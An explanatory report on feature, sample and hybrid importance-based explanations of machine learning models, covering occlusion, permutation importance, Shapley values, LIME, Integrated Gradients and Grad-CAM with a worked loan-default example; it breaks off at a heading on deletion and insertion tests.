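# Importance-based explanations of machine learning models: feature, sample and hybrid methods

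## What is an importance-based explanation?

An importance-based explanation of a machine learning model is a list of scores, each indicating how much one thing contributed to an output of the model, such as a diagnosis or a credit rating. Usually the scores are for parts of the input, such as the words of a text, the pixels of an image or the entries on a form. Some methods instead score the records the model learned from, and others score records and input parts together. All of these methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people.

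### Models, training and gradients

A trained model is a function that takes an input x, which is a row of features x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns an output f(x). In a bank's credit model, the features might be an applicant's income, debt, years in her current job and number of late payments, and the output might be the probability that she will default (fail to repay).

Nobody writes this function by hand. Developers collect training examples, here past borrowers together with a note of whether each one repaid. They also choose a loss, a formula that turns the gap between the model's output and the true outcome into a number. Training is then a search for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that make the total loss

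L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)

as small as possible, where each z is one past borrower, features and outcome together. The search usually relies on a gradient, a list of derivatives that shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly. The same mathematics works on the input side. The gradient of f(x) with respect to the features shows how fast the default probability would change if the applicant's debt, or her income, moved slightly. Explanation methods use gradients of both kinds.

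A person could read a model directly if it had only a handful of parameters. This isn't possible with deep neural networks, which typically take millions to billions of operations to turn an input into a prediction (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022, *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*). Post-hoc methods explain a trained model by running a separate procedure on it, without changing the model. The alternative is to use a model whose own structure people can follow, such as a short decision tree. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) treat this difference as secondary. In their view, the origin of an explanation may affect its quality, but it should not change how anyone uses or evaluates it.

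Explanations can also be local or global. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define a local explanation as one that accounts for an individual decision and a global explanation as one that accounts for the model and its logic as a whole. For example, "Debt raised this applicant's rating the most" is a local explanation, while "Debt matters more than income across all applicants" is a global one.

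### Three answers for one applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and a machine learning model estimates her probability of default at 62%, against an average of 20% for all applicants. The bank turns her down, and she asks why.

The bank could answer with feature importance, also known as feature attribution or, for images, saliency, which gives each feature a score. Her debt added 30 percentage points to the rating, her late payments added 15, and her income subtracted 3. Together these make up the 42 points between her rating and the average. Many methods guarantee that the scores add up in this way, a property known as completeness. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives an example for a decision to deny: age 0.8, income 0.0, education −0.2. Age counted towards denial, income made no difference, and education counted slightly against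 it.

The bank could also explain the prediction by identifying past borrowers in its training data who influenced it. For example, if the developers had trained the model without one man who carried a large debt and defaulted, the applicant's rating would have been 60% instead of 62%. This is sample importance, also known as data attribution or training data attribution. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a common version, which scores a training example by how much the loss on the new case changes when that example is removed from the training set. Removing a "proponent" makes the model do worse on the case, and removing an "opponent" makes it do better. The loss depends on the true outcome, and nobody knows yet whether the applicant would repay, so an analyst has to assume an outcome or score the change in the prediction instead.

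A third reply is that she resembles a past borrower who defaulted, and that the resemblance is mainly in their debt. This explanation names a relevant example and the features that make it relevant, which is what "hybrid method" means in this report. *LEAFAGE* (2018) does this for house prices. It shows a user similar houses from the training data beside a chart of how much each feature mattered. From the two, the user can notice that the similar low-value houses have less living area than the similar high-value ones. Without the features, the applicant could misjudge why the model treats her and the past borrower as similar. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the case of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may suppose that the colour made them similar when the model relied on the shape.

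Influence and resemblance are different, but they are easy to confuse, and the literature sometimes treats them as one. A past borrower can be nearly identical to the applicant and have had almost no effect on the model, because hundreds of others like him would have led it to the same parameters. An unusual record that looks nothing like hers can have changed the model a good deal. Poché and colleagues define similar examples as those closest to the case under study, and influential instances as those with the highest impact on the state of the model. *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) instead groups case-based reasoning (explaining a new case by way of similar old ones) with methods that look for the most influential training points. The audience can also confuse the two. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) notes that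 people can take an influential example as simply another related case, or as a claim about what would have happened without it in training. The difference matters to the bank because, if a past record turns out to contain an error, only the record's influence bears on whether the error affected the applicant's rating.

### A general definition

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes every attribution problem as the search for a function g that scores chosen aspects of a model, given one output. Slightly more generally, for a model f, an input x and a set S, an importance-based explanation is a function g that gives each member s of S a number g(s), its contribution to f(x) under some stated definition of "contribution".

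In feature importance, S contains the features of the input, and in sample importance it contains the training examples. A hybrid method scores examples and, for each example it shows, the features used in the comparison. A credit model with 20 features and 50,000 past borrowers yields 20 feature scores or 50,000 sample scores, and no applicant will read more than the top few sample scores. A global version replaces f(x) with something broader. For example, Chen and colleagues note that global sample importance measures a training example's effect on the model's learned parameters, so it needs no new case.

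An importance score depends heavily on the stated definition. Saying that her debt added 30 points requires a reference for comparison, such as no debt, the average debt, or the debts of randomly drawn applicants. This reference is called the baseline, and a different baseline generally gives a different score. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) central claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is that every feature attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking of features means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

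They also warn against a causal reading. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference distribution. They support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions. A large score for debt therefore describes how the model arrived at 62%, but it doesn't show whether clearing some of her debt would make the applicant more likely to repay.

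### Explanations of other kinds

Sarpong and Commey treat attribution as one narrow form of explanation among several.

A rule states conditions that are enough for an outcome. For example, if debt exceeds half of yearly income and there was a late payment in the past year, the model predicts default. Rules don't score each feature, but their conditions specify where they apply, and researchers can count how many applicants a rule covers.

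A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with 4,000 less debt you would have got the loan". *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) proposes counterfactuals as an alternative to importance weights, with credit scoring as one of its cases. Importance scores do not convert easily into counterfactuals. One could set the applicant's most important features to their baseline values and see whether the decision changes, but Chen and colleagues warn that the resulting applicant would probably be unrealistic or very different from the real one.

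Concept-based explanations use ideas that may not match any single input feature, such as "financial strain" in a loan file or "stripes" in a photograph. They are not sharply separate from importance methods, since *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) observes that one can score concepts in much the same way as features.

Analyses of internal components try to identify which neurons, layers or circuits inside a network produced an output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), aims to explain how a model turns inputs into outputs by studying its internal representations and mechanisms. The survey distinguishes this field from input attribution but includes training data attribution, because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic interpretability. They study the internals to form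 a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to test it.

### How firm is the three-way split?

Chen and colleagues' taxonomy is close to the division into feature, sample and hybrid methods, but it has no hybrid class. It first separates explanations that relate features to outputs from explanations based on training examples. They divide the feature group into feature attribution, counterfactuals and approximation (simple models or rules that imitate the original over some region). The training-example group has a single class, sample importance, which they leave undivided because researchers had given it less attention. Each of the four classes has a local and a global version, which makes eight in total.

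Other work uses a different third category. Crabbé's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability of Neural Networks Latent Representations* (2024), covers feature importance, example-based and concept-based explanations. Zhang and colleagues use features, data and components. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists feature attributions, examples and "function-based" explanations, its term for models that people can interpret directly. A survey organised around data by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguishes feature attribution, the influence of training data and insights from domain knowledge.

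Schwalbe and Finzel took the widest view, merging the terms of more than 50 surveys into one taxonomy. Their list of output types includes examples, prototypes (typical instances that stand for a group), contrastive cases, feature importance, rules and several kinds of plot and graph, with "combinations" as the last entry. They use the word "hybrid" in an unrelated sense, for a method that needs access to part of a model's internals. They list influence functions, the best-known technique for scoring training examples, separately, among methods that explain how a model develops during training.

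Authors who otherwise disagree still distinguish feature-based from example-based explanations, but they do not share a separate hybrid class. They usually group case-based reasoning with the example-based methods. Poché and colleagues do so, as does Crabbé's thesis, and *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) treats "case-based" and "example-based" as synonyms. The argument for a separate class is that some case-based methods score features as well as retrieve examples, so they have the weaknesses of feature scores too. "Feature, sample, hybrid" is therefore a useful way to sort methods, though not an agreed standard.

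### The same techniques in different branches

Zhang and colleagues argue that the branches have more in common than one would expect from their separate literatures. Three techniques recur: perturbation (change something and observe the result), gradients, and linear approximation (fit a simple weighted sum that imitates the model). Here is how each applies to the loan applicant.

| Technique | Scoring her debt | Scoring one past borrower |
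|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Replace her debt with a baseline value and run the model again | Delete the borrower, train the model again and run it on her |
| Gradient | Measure how fast her rating changes as her debt moves slightly | Compare the parameter changes that the borrower's record calls for with those that her own case would call for |
| Linear approximation | Switch her features on and off many times, fit a weighted sum to the ratings, and read off the weight on debt | Train on many subsets of borrowers, fit a weighted sum that predicts her rating from who was in the subset, and read off the borrower's weight |

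The parallel extends to internal components, where researchers disturb a neuron or a layer and observe how the output changes. It also extends to specific methods. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, has versions for features, training examples and neurons.

The table does not show that perturbing features and perturbing the training set can require very different amounts of computation. Perturbing a feature requires running the model once more, whereas the simplest way to perturb the training set requires retraining the model.

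The view that importance-based methods share a common basis is fairly well supported for feature methods. Zhang and colleagues draw on earlier work by Han and others, which showed that eight prominent feature methods all approximate the model near the input with a simpler one, and differ only in what they count as "near" and how they measure the error. Zhang and colleagues offer the same idea as a hypothesis for methods that score training data or model components. They also concede that methods in different branches compute gradients for different purposes, and they discuss the opposing view that the branches developed around separate problems and will do better if they stay separate. For example, a method for scoring training examples competes with data selection techniques, which have no bearing on feature scores.

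The hybrid branch has a further gap. Crabbé and van der Schaar found example-based methods harder to unify than feature methods and split them into two families. The first uses the loss and matches the right-hand column above. The second uses the model's internal representations to find training examples that the network encodes similarly to the new one. Finding the past borrower who most resembles the applicant belongs to this second family, but the three techniques do not include plain retrieval by similarity.

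## How is the importance of a feature calculated?

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a person can read a feature's importance from the formula. For example, a bank might estimate default risk as 0.05, plus 0.01 for every thousand of debt, minus 0.002 for every thousand of income. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, explain that the sign of a weight gives the direction of a feature's influence and its size gives the strength. They add that this reading becomes unreliable when the features are correlated.

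In most other models, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Take a credit model with only two features, income and debt, and an applicant with a low income and a large debt. Assume for now that the bank can run the model with a feature missing, by putting something typical in its place. Her predicted risk of default is then:

| Features supplied | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
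| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Debt only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Together the two features raise the risk by 0.70. It isn't obvious how to divide this between them, because income adds 0.10 on its own but 0.40 when the debt is already present.

### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct method is to remove a feature, run the model again and record how far the output falls. For images, researchers call this occlusion. The score of feature i is

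f(x) − f(x without feature i).

Removing income lowers the risk from 0.90 to 0.50, so income scores 0.40. Removing debt lowers it from 0.90 to 0.30, so debt scores 0.60. These scores sum to 1.00, although the risk rose by only 0.70. The extra 0.30 is risk that the model adds only when a low income and a large debt occur together. Removing either feature eliminates it, so the method counts it twice.

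Starting with no features and adding one has the opposite problem. Income scores 0.10 and debt 0.30, which leaves out the joint effect of 0.30. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) calls the effect of adding a feature to an otherwise typical case its standalone effect, and the effect of removing it from the real case its in-context effect. The difference between them is the interaction effect, which is 0.30 for both features here.

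Removal can also produce scores that are too low. Suppose a loan file records the same debt in two fields, and the model predicts high risk if either field shows it. Removing either field alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other still shows the debt, so both fields score zero.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the image version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the square moves across the image in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, and how the changes in output form a heat map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's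 face, and the network classified the image as "tennis ball" when the ball was still visible.

Occlusion only needs the model's outputs, so it works on any model. It requires one run of the model per feature or region. Moving a square across a 14 by 14 grid of positions takes 196 runs, plus one for the original image.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on one feature. An analyst takes borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows, shuffles the debt column so that each borrower is assigned another borrower's debt, and measures how much the model's loss increases. Shuffling keeps the same debts in the column but removes their information about who repaid.

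Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace the idea to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

reliance = expected loss with the feature scrambled ÷ expected loss with the original data.

If scrambling debt raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.15, the model's reliance on debt is 1.5. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a value of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. Values below 1 can occur when the model's predicted risk rises with a feature that lowers the true risk, so scrambling the feature reduces the loss.

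This score measures a feature's effect on accuracy, which can differ from its effect on the output. Suppose a bank's model responds strongly to the last digit of an applicant's phone number, which is unrelated to repayment and to every other feature. The digit would shift every applicant's rating, and removing it would reveal that effect. But replacing it with another random digit would not change accuracy on average, so the expected reliance would be 1.

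The ratio also describes only one model. Fisher and colleagues pointed out that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. They therefore proposed reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen type whose loss is close to the best. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, by studying models that predict its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in those scores.

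### Shapley values

The Shapley value resolves the double counting by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. With two features there are two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Debt first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The averages sum to 0.70, exactly the rise in risk. Each feature receives its standalone effect plus half of the joint 0.30.

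For d features, let v(S) be the model's output when it receives only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley derived this formula in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a group of players. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

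- Efficiency: the scores sum to the total, here v(both) − v(neither).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two models' outputs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two models.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized the formula under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The paper considers explanations that give each feature one number and approximate the output by adding these numbers, and shows that only Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy means the numbers add up exactly to the output. Missingness means a feature absent from the case scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to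 every set of other features, the feature's score does not fall.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use two small models of disease risk to show why consistency matters. In Model A, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. In Model B, a cough adds 10, so the risk is 10 for a cough alone and 90 for both symptoms. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the average risk is 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B.

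An earlier method, by Ando Saabas, follows a patient's path through a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in average risk when the tree splits on it. Model A splits on fever first, and the average risk rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever scores 20 and cough 40. Model B splits on cough first, and the average rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough scores 25 and fever 40. Model B relies more on cough than Model A does, yet cough's score is lower. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives each feature 30 in Model A, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in Model B. Lundberg and colleagues found the same inconsistency in "gain" and "split count", two global measures that popular tree software reports.

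They also asked 34 people, recruited online, to divide the 60-point rise in Model A between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This is only weak evidence that Shapley values match intuition, because the model treats the two symptoms identically, so an equal split is the obvious choice.

Even a fair division doesn't show how the features work together. Lundberg and colleagues therefore report interactions separately. In the loan case, this gives main effects of 0.10 for income and 0.30 for debt, and an interaction of 0.30 between them. Oh argues that this is still incomplete, because the same interaction value can arise both when two features substitute for each other and when one feature switches another off. He therefore labels how each feature acts, for example "amplified", "redundant" or "gated". On eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical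 SHAP values received different labels.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) applies linear approximation to a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that are each present (1) or absent (0). For text, the parts are words. For images, they are "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
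2. Create many variants of the case by switching parts off at random.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, with a limit K on how many parts may have a non-zero weight.

The fit in step 5 makes the following total as small as possible:

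Σ closeness(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²,

where z is a variant and g is the weighted sum.

The loan case has only four variants, so one can do the fit by hand. Suppose the original has weight 1, the variants missing one feature have weight 1/2 each, and the variant missing both has weight 1/4. The best weighted sum is then roughly 0.07, plus 0.30 if income is present and 0.50 if debt is present. It predicts 0.87 for the applicant instead of 0.90, and its two feature scores sum to 0.80 instead of 0.70.

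These scores depend on the closeness weights. If all four variants count equally, income scores 0.25 and debt 0.45, the same as their Shapley values. If the weight falls very steeply with distance, the scores approach 0.40 and 0.60, the results of removing one feature at a time. The setting σ therefore determines what the scores measure. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing such settings by rule of thumb.

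Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The scores revealed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy did not show.

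On a laptop, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds with 5,000 variants. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues identify two limits. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, no set of patches can explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, a weighted sum may not fit it well.

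### Calculating Shapley values at scale

An exact Shapley calculation requires the model's output for every subset of features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. For 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets, and for 100 features the number has 31 digits. If the bank fills in missing features by averaging over 100 past applicants, each subset takes 100 runs of the model. Practical methods therefore estimate the scores or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

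A simple estimate draws random orders of the features, records what each feature adds in each order and takes the averages. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead adapts LIME's weighted fit. It weights a variant with s of the d features present by

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. This weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the weighted sum to match the model exactly at both ends. In the loan case, the fit must therefore start at 0.20 and its two scores must sum to 0.70. The variants with one feature have equal weights, and the best fit gives 0.25 and 0.45.

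With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a variant a weight of 0.25 if one or three features are present and 0.125 if two are. It gives variants with almost no features the same weight as variants with almost all of them, whereas LIME gives more weight to variants close to the original. Kernel SHAP works on any model, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model runs than sampling random feature orders to reach similar accuracy. Its scores are still estimates when the number of variants is limited.

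Tree SHAP avoids this estimation for models built from decision trees. At a split on a feature in the subset, it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on a feature outside the subset, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Repeating this for all 2ᵈ subsets would be too slow, so the algorithm goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that reach each leaf.

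As a result, the number of operations no longer doubles with every added feature. For d features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, it falls from the order of T × L × 2ᵈ to T × L × D². Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

There is no equally fast exact method for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP calculates values for small components of a network and passes them backwards to the input. It is quick, but its results are approximate.

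### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest gradient method uses the gradient itself as the list of importance scores. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes Simonyan and colleagues' version for images. Near a given image, the network's score for a class is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are the derivatives of the class score at that image. One backward pass through the network calculates all of these derivatives, however many pixels there are. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with perturbation methods, which need at least as many runs as there are features.

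To take a gradient in the loan case, the features must vary smoothly. Let i run from 0 (a typical income) to 1 (her income), and let d do the same for debt. One formula that fits the four risks is

f(i, d) = 0.20 + 0.10i + 0.30d + 0.30id.

At her actual values, where i and d are both 1, the slope is 0.40 for income and 0.60 for debt. These slopes equal the removal scores, so they also count the joint effect twice.

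Flat regions cause a worse problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

A function f(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, so the gradient method gives x no importance there. Yet x accounts for the entire difference between f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1. A credit model behaves like this if its risk rating reaches a ceiling at some level of debt. For an applicant far above that level, a little more or less debt doesn't change her rating, even though debt is the reason for it.

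Integrated Gradients solves this by measuring the gradient along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The input moves in a straight line between them, and the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα,

which is the distance the feature travels multiplied by its average slope on the way. For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, the distance is 2 and the score is 1. In the loan formula, income's slope rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.40 along the path and debt's from 0.30 to 0.60, so Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 and 0.45.

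Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking whether the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), as they should, and adding points if the sum is off.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies integrated gradients with two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use their own rules to pass contributions back from layer to layer, can violate implementation invariance.

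Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use revised sets of axioms to prove that the method is unique within a class of attribution methods. One set combines linearity, completeness and dummy with symmetric monotonicity, a stronger form of symmetry.

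Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in the loan case, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each number 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Both methods satisfy sensible axioms, so the axioms alone don't determine a single correct score.

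### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image rather than individual pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which detect visual patterns by sliding small filters over the image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid that shows where its pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the maps of the last convolutional layer, because they represent object parts and still show where those parts are.

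The procedure begins with yᶜ, the network's score for a class c such as "cat". Software calculates how yᶜ would change with every cell of every activation map Aᵏ. The average over the cells of one map gives that map a weight, αₖᶜ, which expresses how much its pattern supports "cat". The heat map is then

max(0, Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ),

calculated cell by cell. Setting negative values to zero removes regions that count against "cat", which probably belong to other classes. Finally, the software stretches the result to the size of the image.

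In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14, so the heat map can locate a cat but not its stripes. Multiplying the map by a pixel-level gradient image gives finer detail. The heat maps closely resembled those from occlusion, and computing them took one forward pass and part of a backward pass. An earlier method, CAM, needed a particular network design, and redesigning and retraining a network for it raised the classification error by about 3 percentage points. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged.

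*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) places Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in one family of methods that compute scores by multiplying a gradient by the distance from a baseline. According to the paper, these methods differ mainly in the baseline they use and in how they average the gradients.

### What does "absent" mean?

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the baseline has to supply a value for it. In the linear model at the start, each thousand of debt adds 0.01 to the risk. For an applicant who owes 30,000, debt scores 0.30 against a baseline of no debt, 0.05 against an average debt of 25,000, and −0.10 against a group that owes 40,000. All three scores are correct because each measures the effect of the applicant's debt relative to a different baseline.

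For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline, and for text they use an input in which every word's numerical representation is zero. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel a score of zero because its value does not change along the path, even if the pixel belongs to a black cat that the network recognised.

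An analyst can draw replacement values from data and average the model's outputs instead of using a single baseline. Marginal replacement uses the debt of a randomly chosen applicant. Conditional replacement uses the debt of an applicant who resembles this one in the features that are present, such as someone with the same income.

The choice can determine whether a feature has any importance at all. Suppose half of all applicants have a low income and a large debt, and the other half have a high income and a small debt. The model ignores income and predicts a risk of 0.40 for a large debt and 0.10 for a small one, an average of 0.25. For an applicant with a low income and a large debt, the Shapley calculation gives:

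| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output with income only | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Output with debt only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Output with both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score for income | 0 | 0.075 |
| Score for debt | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Under conditional replacement, the applicant's low income implies a large debt, so income gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Marginal replacement avoids this, but it creates applicants who don't exist, such as people with a low income and a small debt. If a model uses both features, its output for such applicants may be arbitrary, because no training example resembled them.

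Oh describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and says the right choice depends on the purpose. An auditor checking whether the model uses income needs the marginal version, while an analyst who wants to know what income reveals about risk has a reason to prefer the conditional one.

SHAP has been ambiguous from the start about whether it uses the conditional or the marginal version. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee initially defined v(S) by conditioning on the observed features, but suggested assuming that the features are independent to make the calculation practical. That assumption turns v(S) into the marginal version. Tree SHAP is also meant to estimate conditional averages, but it does so from the splits in each tree. A tree that never splits on income gives income a score of 0,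 so in the example above its scores would match the marginal column.

Sarpong and Commey stress that the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values holds only after someone has fixed v, and that it doesn't determine which v to choose. Two analysts can therefore report different values for "the SHAP value of income", such as 0 and 0.075, for the same applicant and the same model.

### Feature scores for language models

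A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose a bank gives the model a loan file of 2,000 tokens and asks for a recommendation. Before calculating importance scores, an analyst must decide which output to explain and what counts as one feature.

If the answer is a single word, such as "decline", the output can be the probability of that word. For a longer answer, the analyst can keep the text of the answer fixed, change the file and measure the probability the model assigns to the same answer. Adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities gives one number for the whole answer.

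Input features can also be scored separately for each output token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017 for a translation system, using Integrated Gradients. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the method attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 points on the path, more than for their other models, because the network was highly non-linear.

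Zhang and colleagues name tokens as the usual features of text, but single tokens interact strongly. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* uses the sentence "the movie is not that bad" as an example of highlighted text. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, so the score for "bad" depends on whether "not" is present. Whole passages, such as a bank statement, an employer's letter or a credit report in the loan file, are more self-contained. A passage score identifies which document mattered, but not which sentence within it.

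Passages also reduce the cost of methods that remove text. If the 2,000 tokens form 20 passages and the analyst explains one number for the whole answer, the work is roughly:

| Method | Tokens as features | Passages as features |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | 2,001 runs | 21 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | 2²⁰⁰⁰ runs | about 1 million runs |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward and backward pass | the same, then add up the tokens |
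| Integrated Gradients, 100 points | 100 forward and backward passes | the same, then add up the tokens |

Removal methods compare better with gradient methods when the analyst wants separate scores for each of 100 output tokens. One run with a passage removed gives the new probabilities of all 100 tokens, so removal needs no more runs than it would for a single token. Gradient methods generally need a separate backward pass for each token. They also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

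Importance scores can also be computed from attention weights, which determine how much each token in many language models draws on each of the others. This takes less computation because the weights are available after a single run. Deng and colleagues list methods that combine these weights into scores as a separate family of attribution. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the weights cover only part of a word's influence, because in the recurrent networks they discussed, a word could also affect the output through the network's memory.

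More recent research looks for interactions between features. Twenty passages form 190 pairs, but 2,000 tokens form almost 2 million, too many to test one by one. Oh cites work by Butler and colleagues (2025) that extends the search to large language models. The method relies on the assumption that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few groups of features interact strongly, and searches for those groups.

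## Do feature importance scores describe the model correctly?

A correctly calculated importance score can still mislead, because its definition may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, an applicant who learns that debt added 30 points to her rating may conclude that owing less would lower the rating, but the score may not support that. Researchers discuss this problem as one of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does.

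### Why there is usually no answer key

Feature importance scores are hard to check because the true contribution of each feature isn't known. In the two-feature loan example, income scored 0.10, 0.40 or 0.25 depending on the method, even though the bank has the model's output for every combination. More data about the model wouldn't show which score is the true contribution.

In their 2025 survey of the theory, Deng and colleagues list the lack of ground truth as one of the core obstacles to testing attribution methods. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as using artificial datasets whose important features are known or comparing the scores with human judgement. According to the survey, none is widely accepted as objective, and different substitutes often lead to very different conclusions.

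Human judgement is a particularly doubtful standard. A person marking the important words in the messages about atheism that Ribeiro and colleagues used would not have chosen "Posting", so LIME would have scored worse for correctly reporting that the model relied on it.

### Deletion and insertion tests

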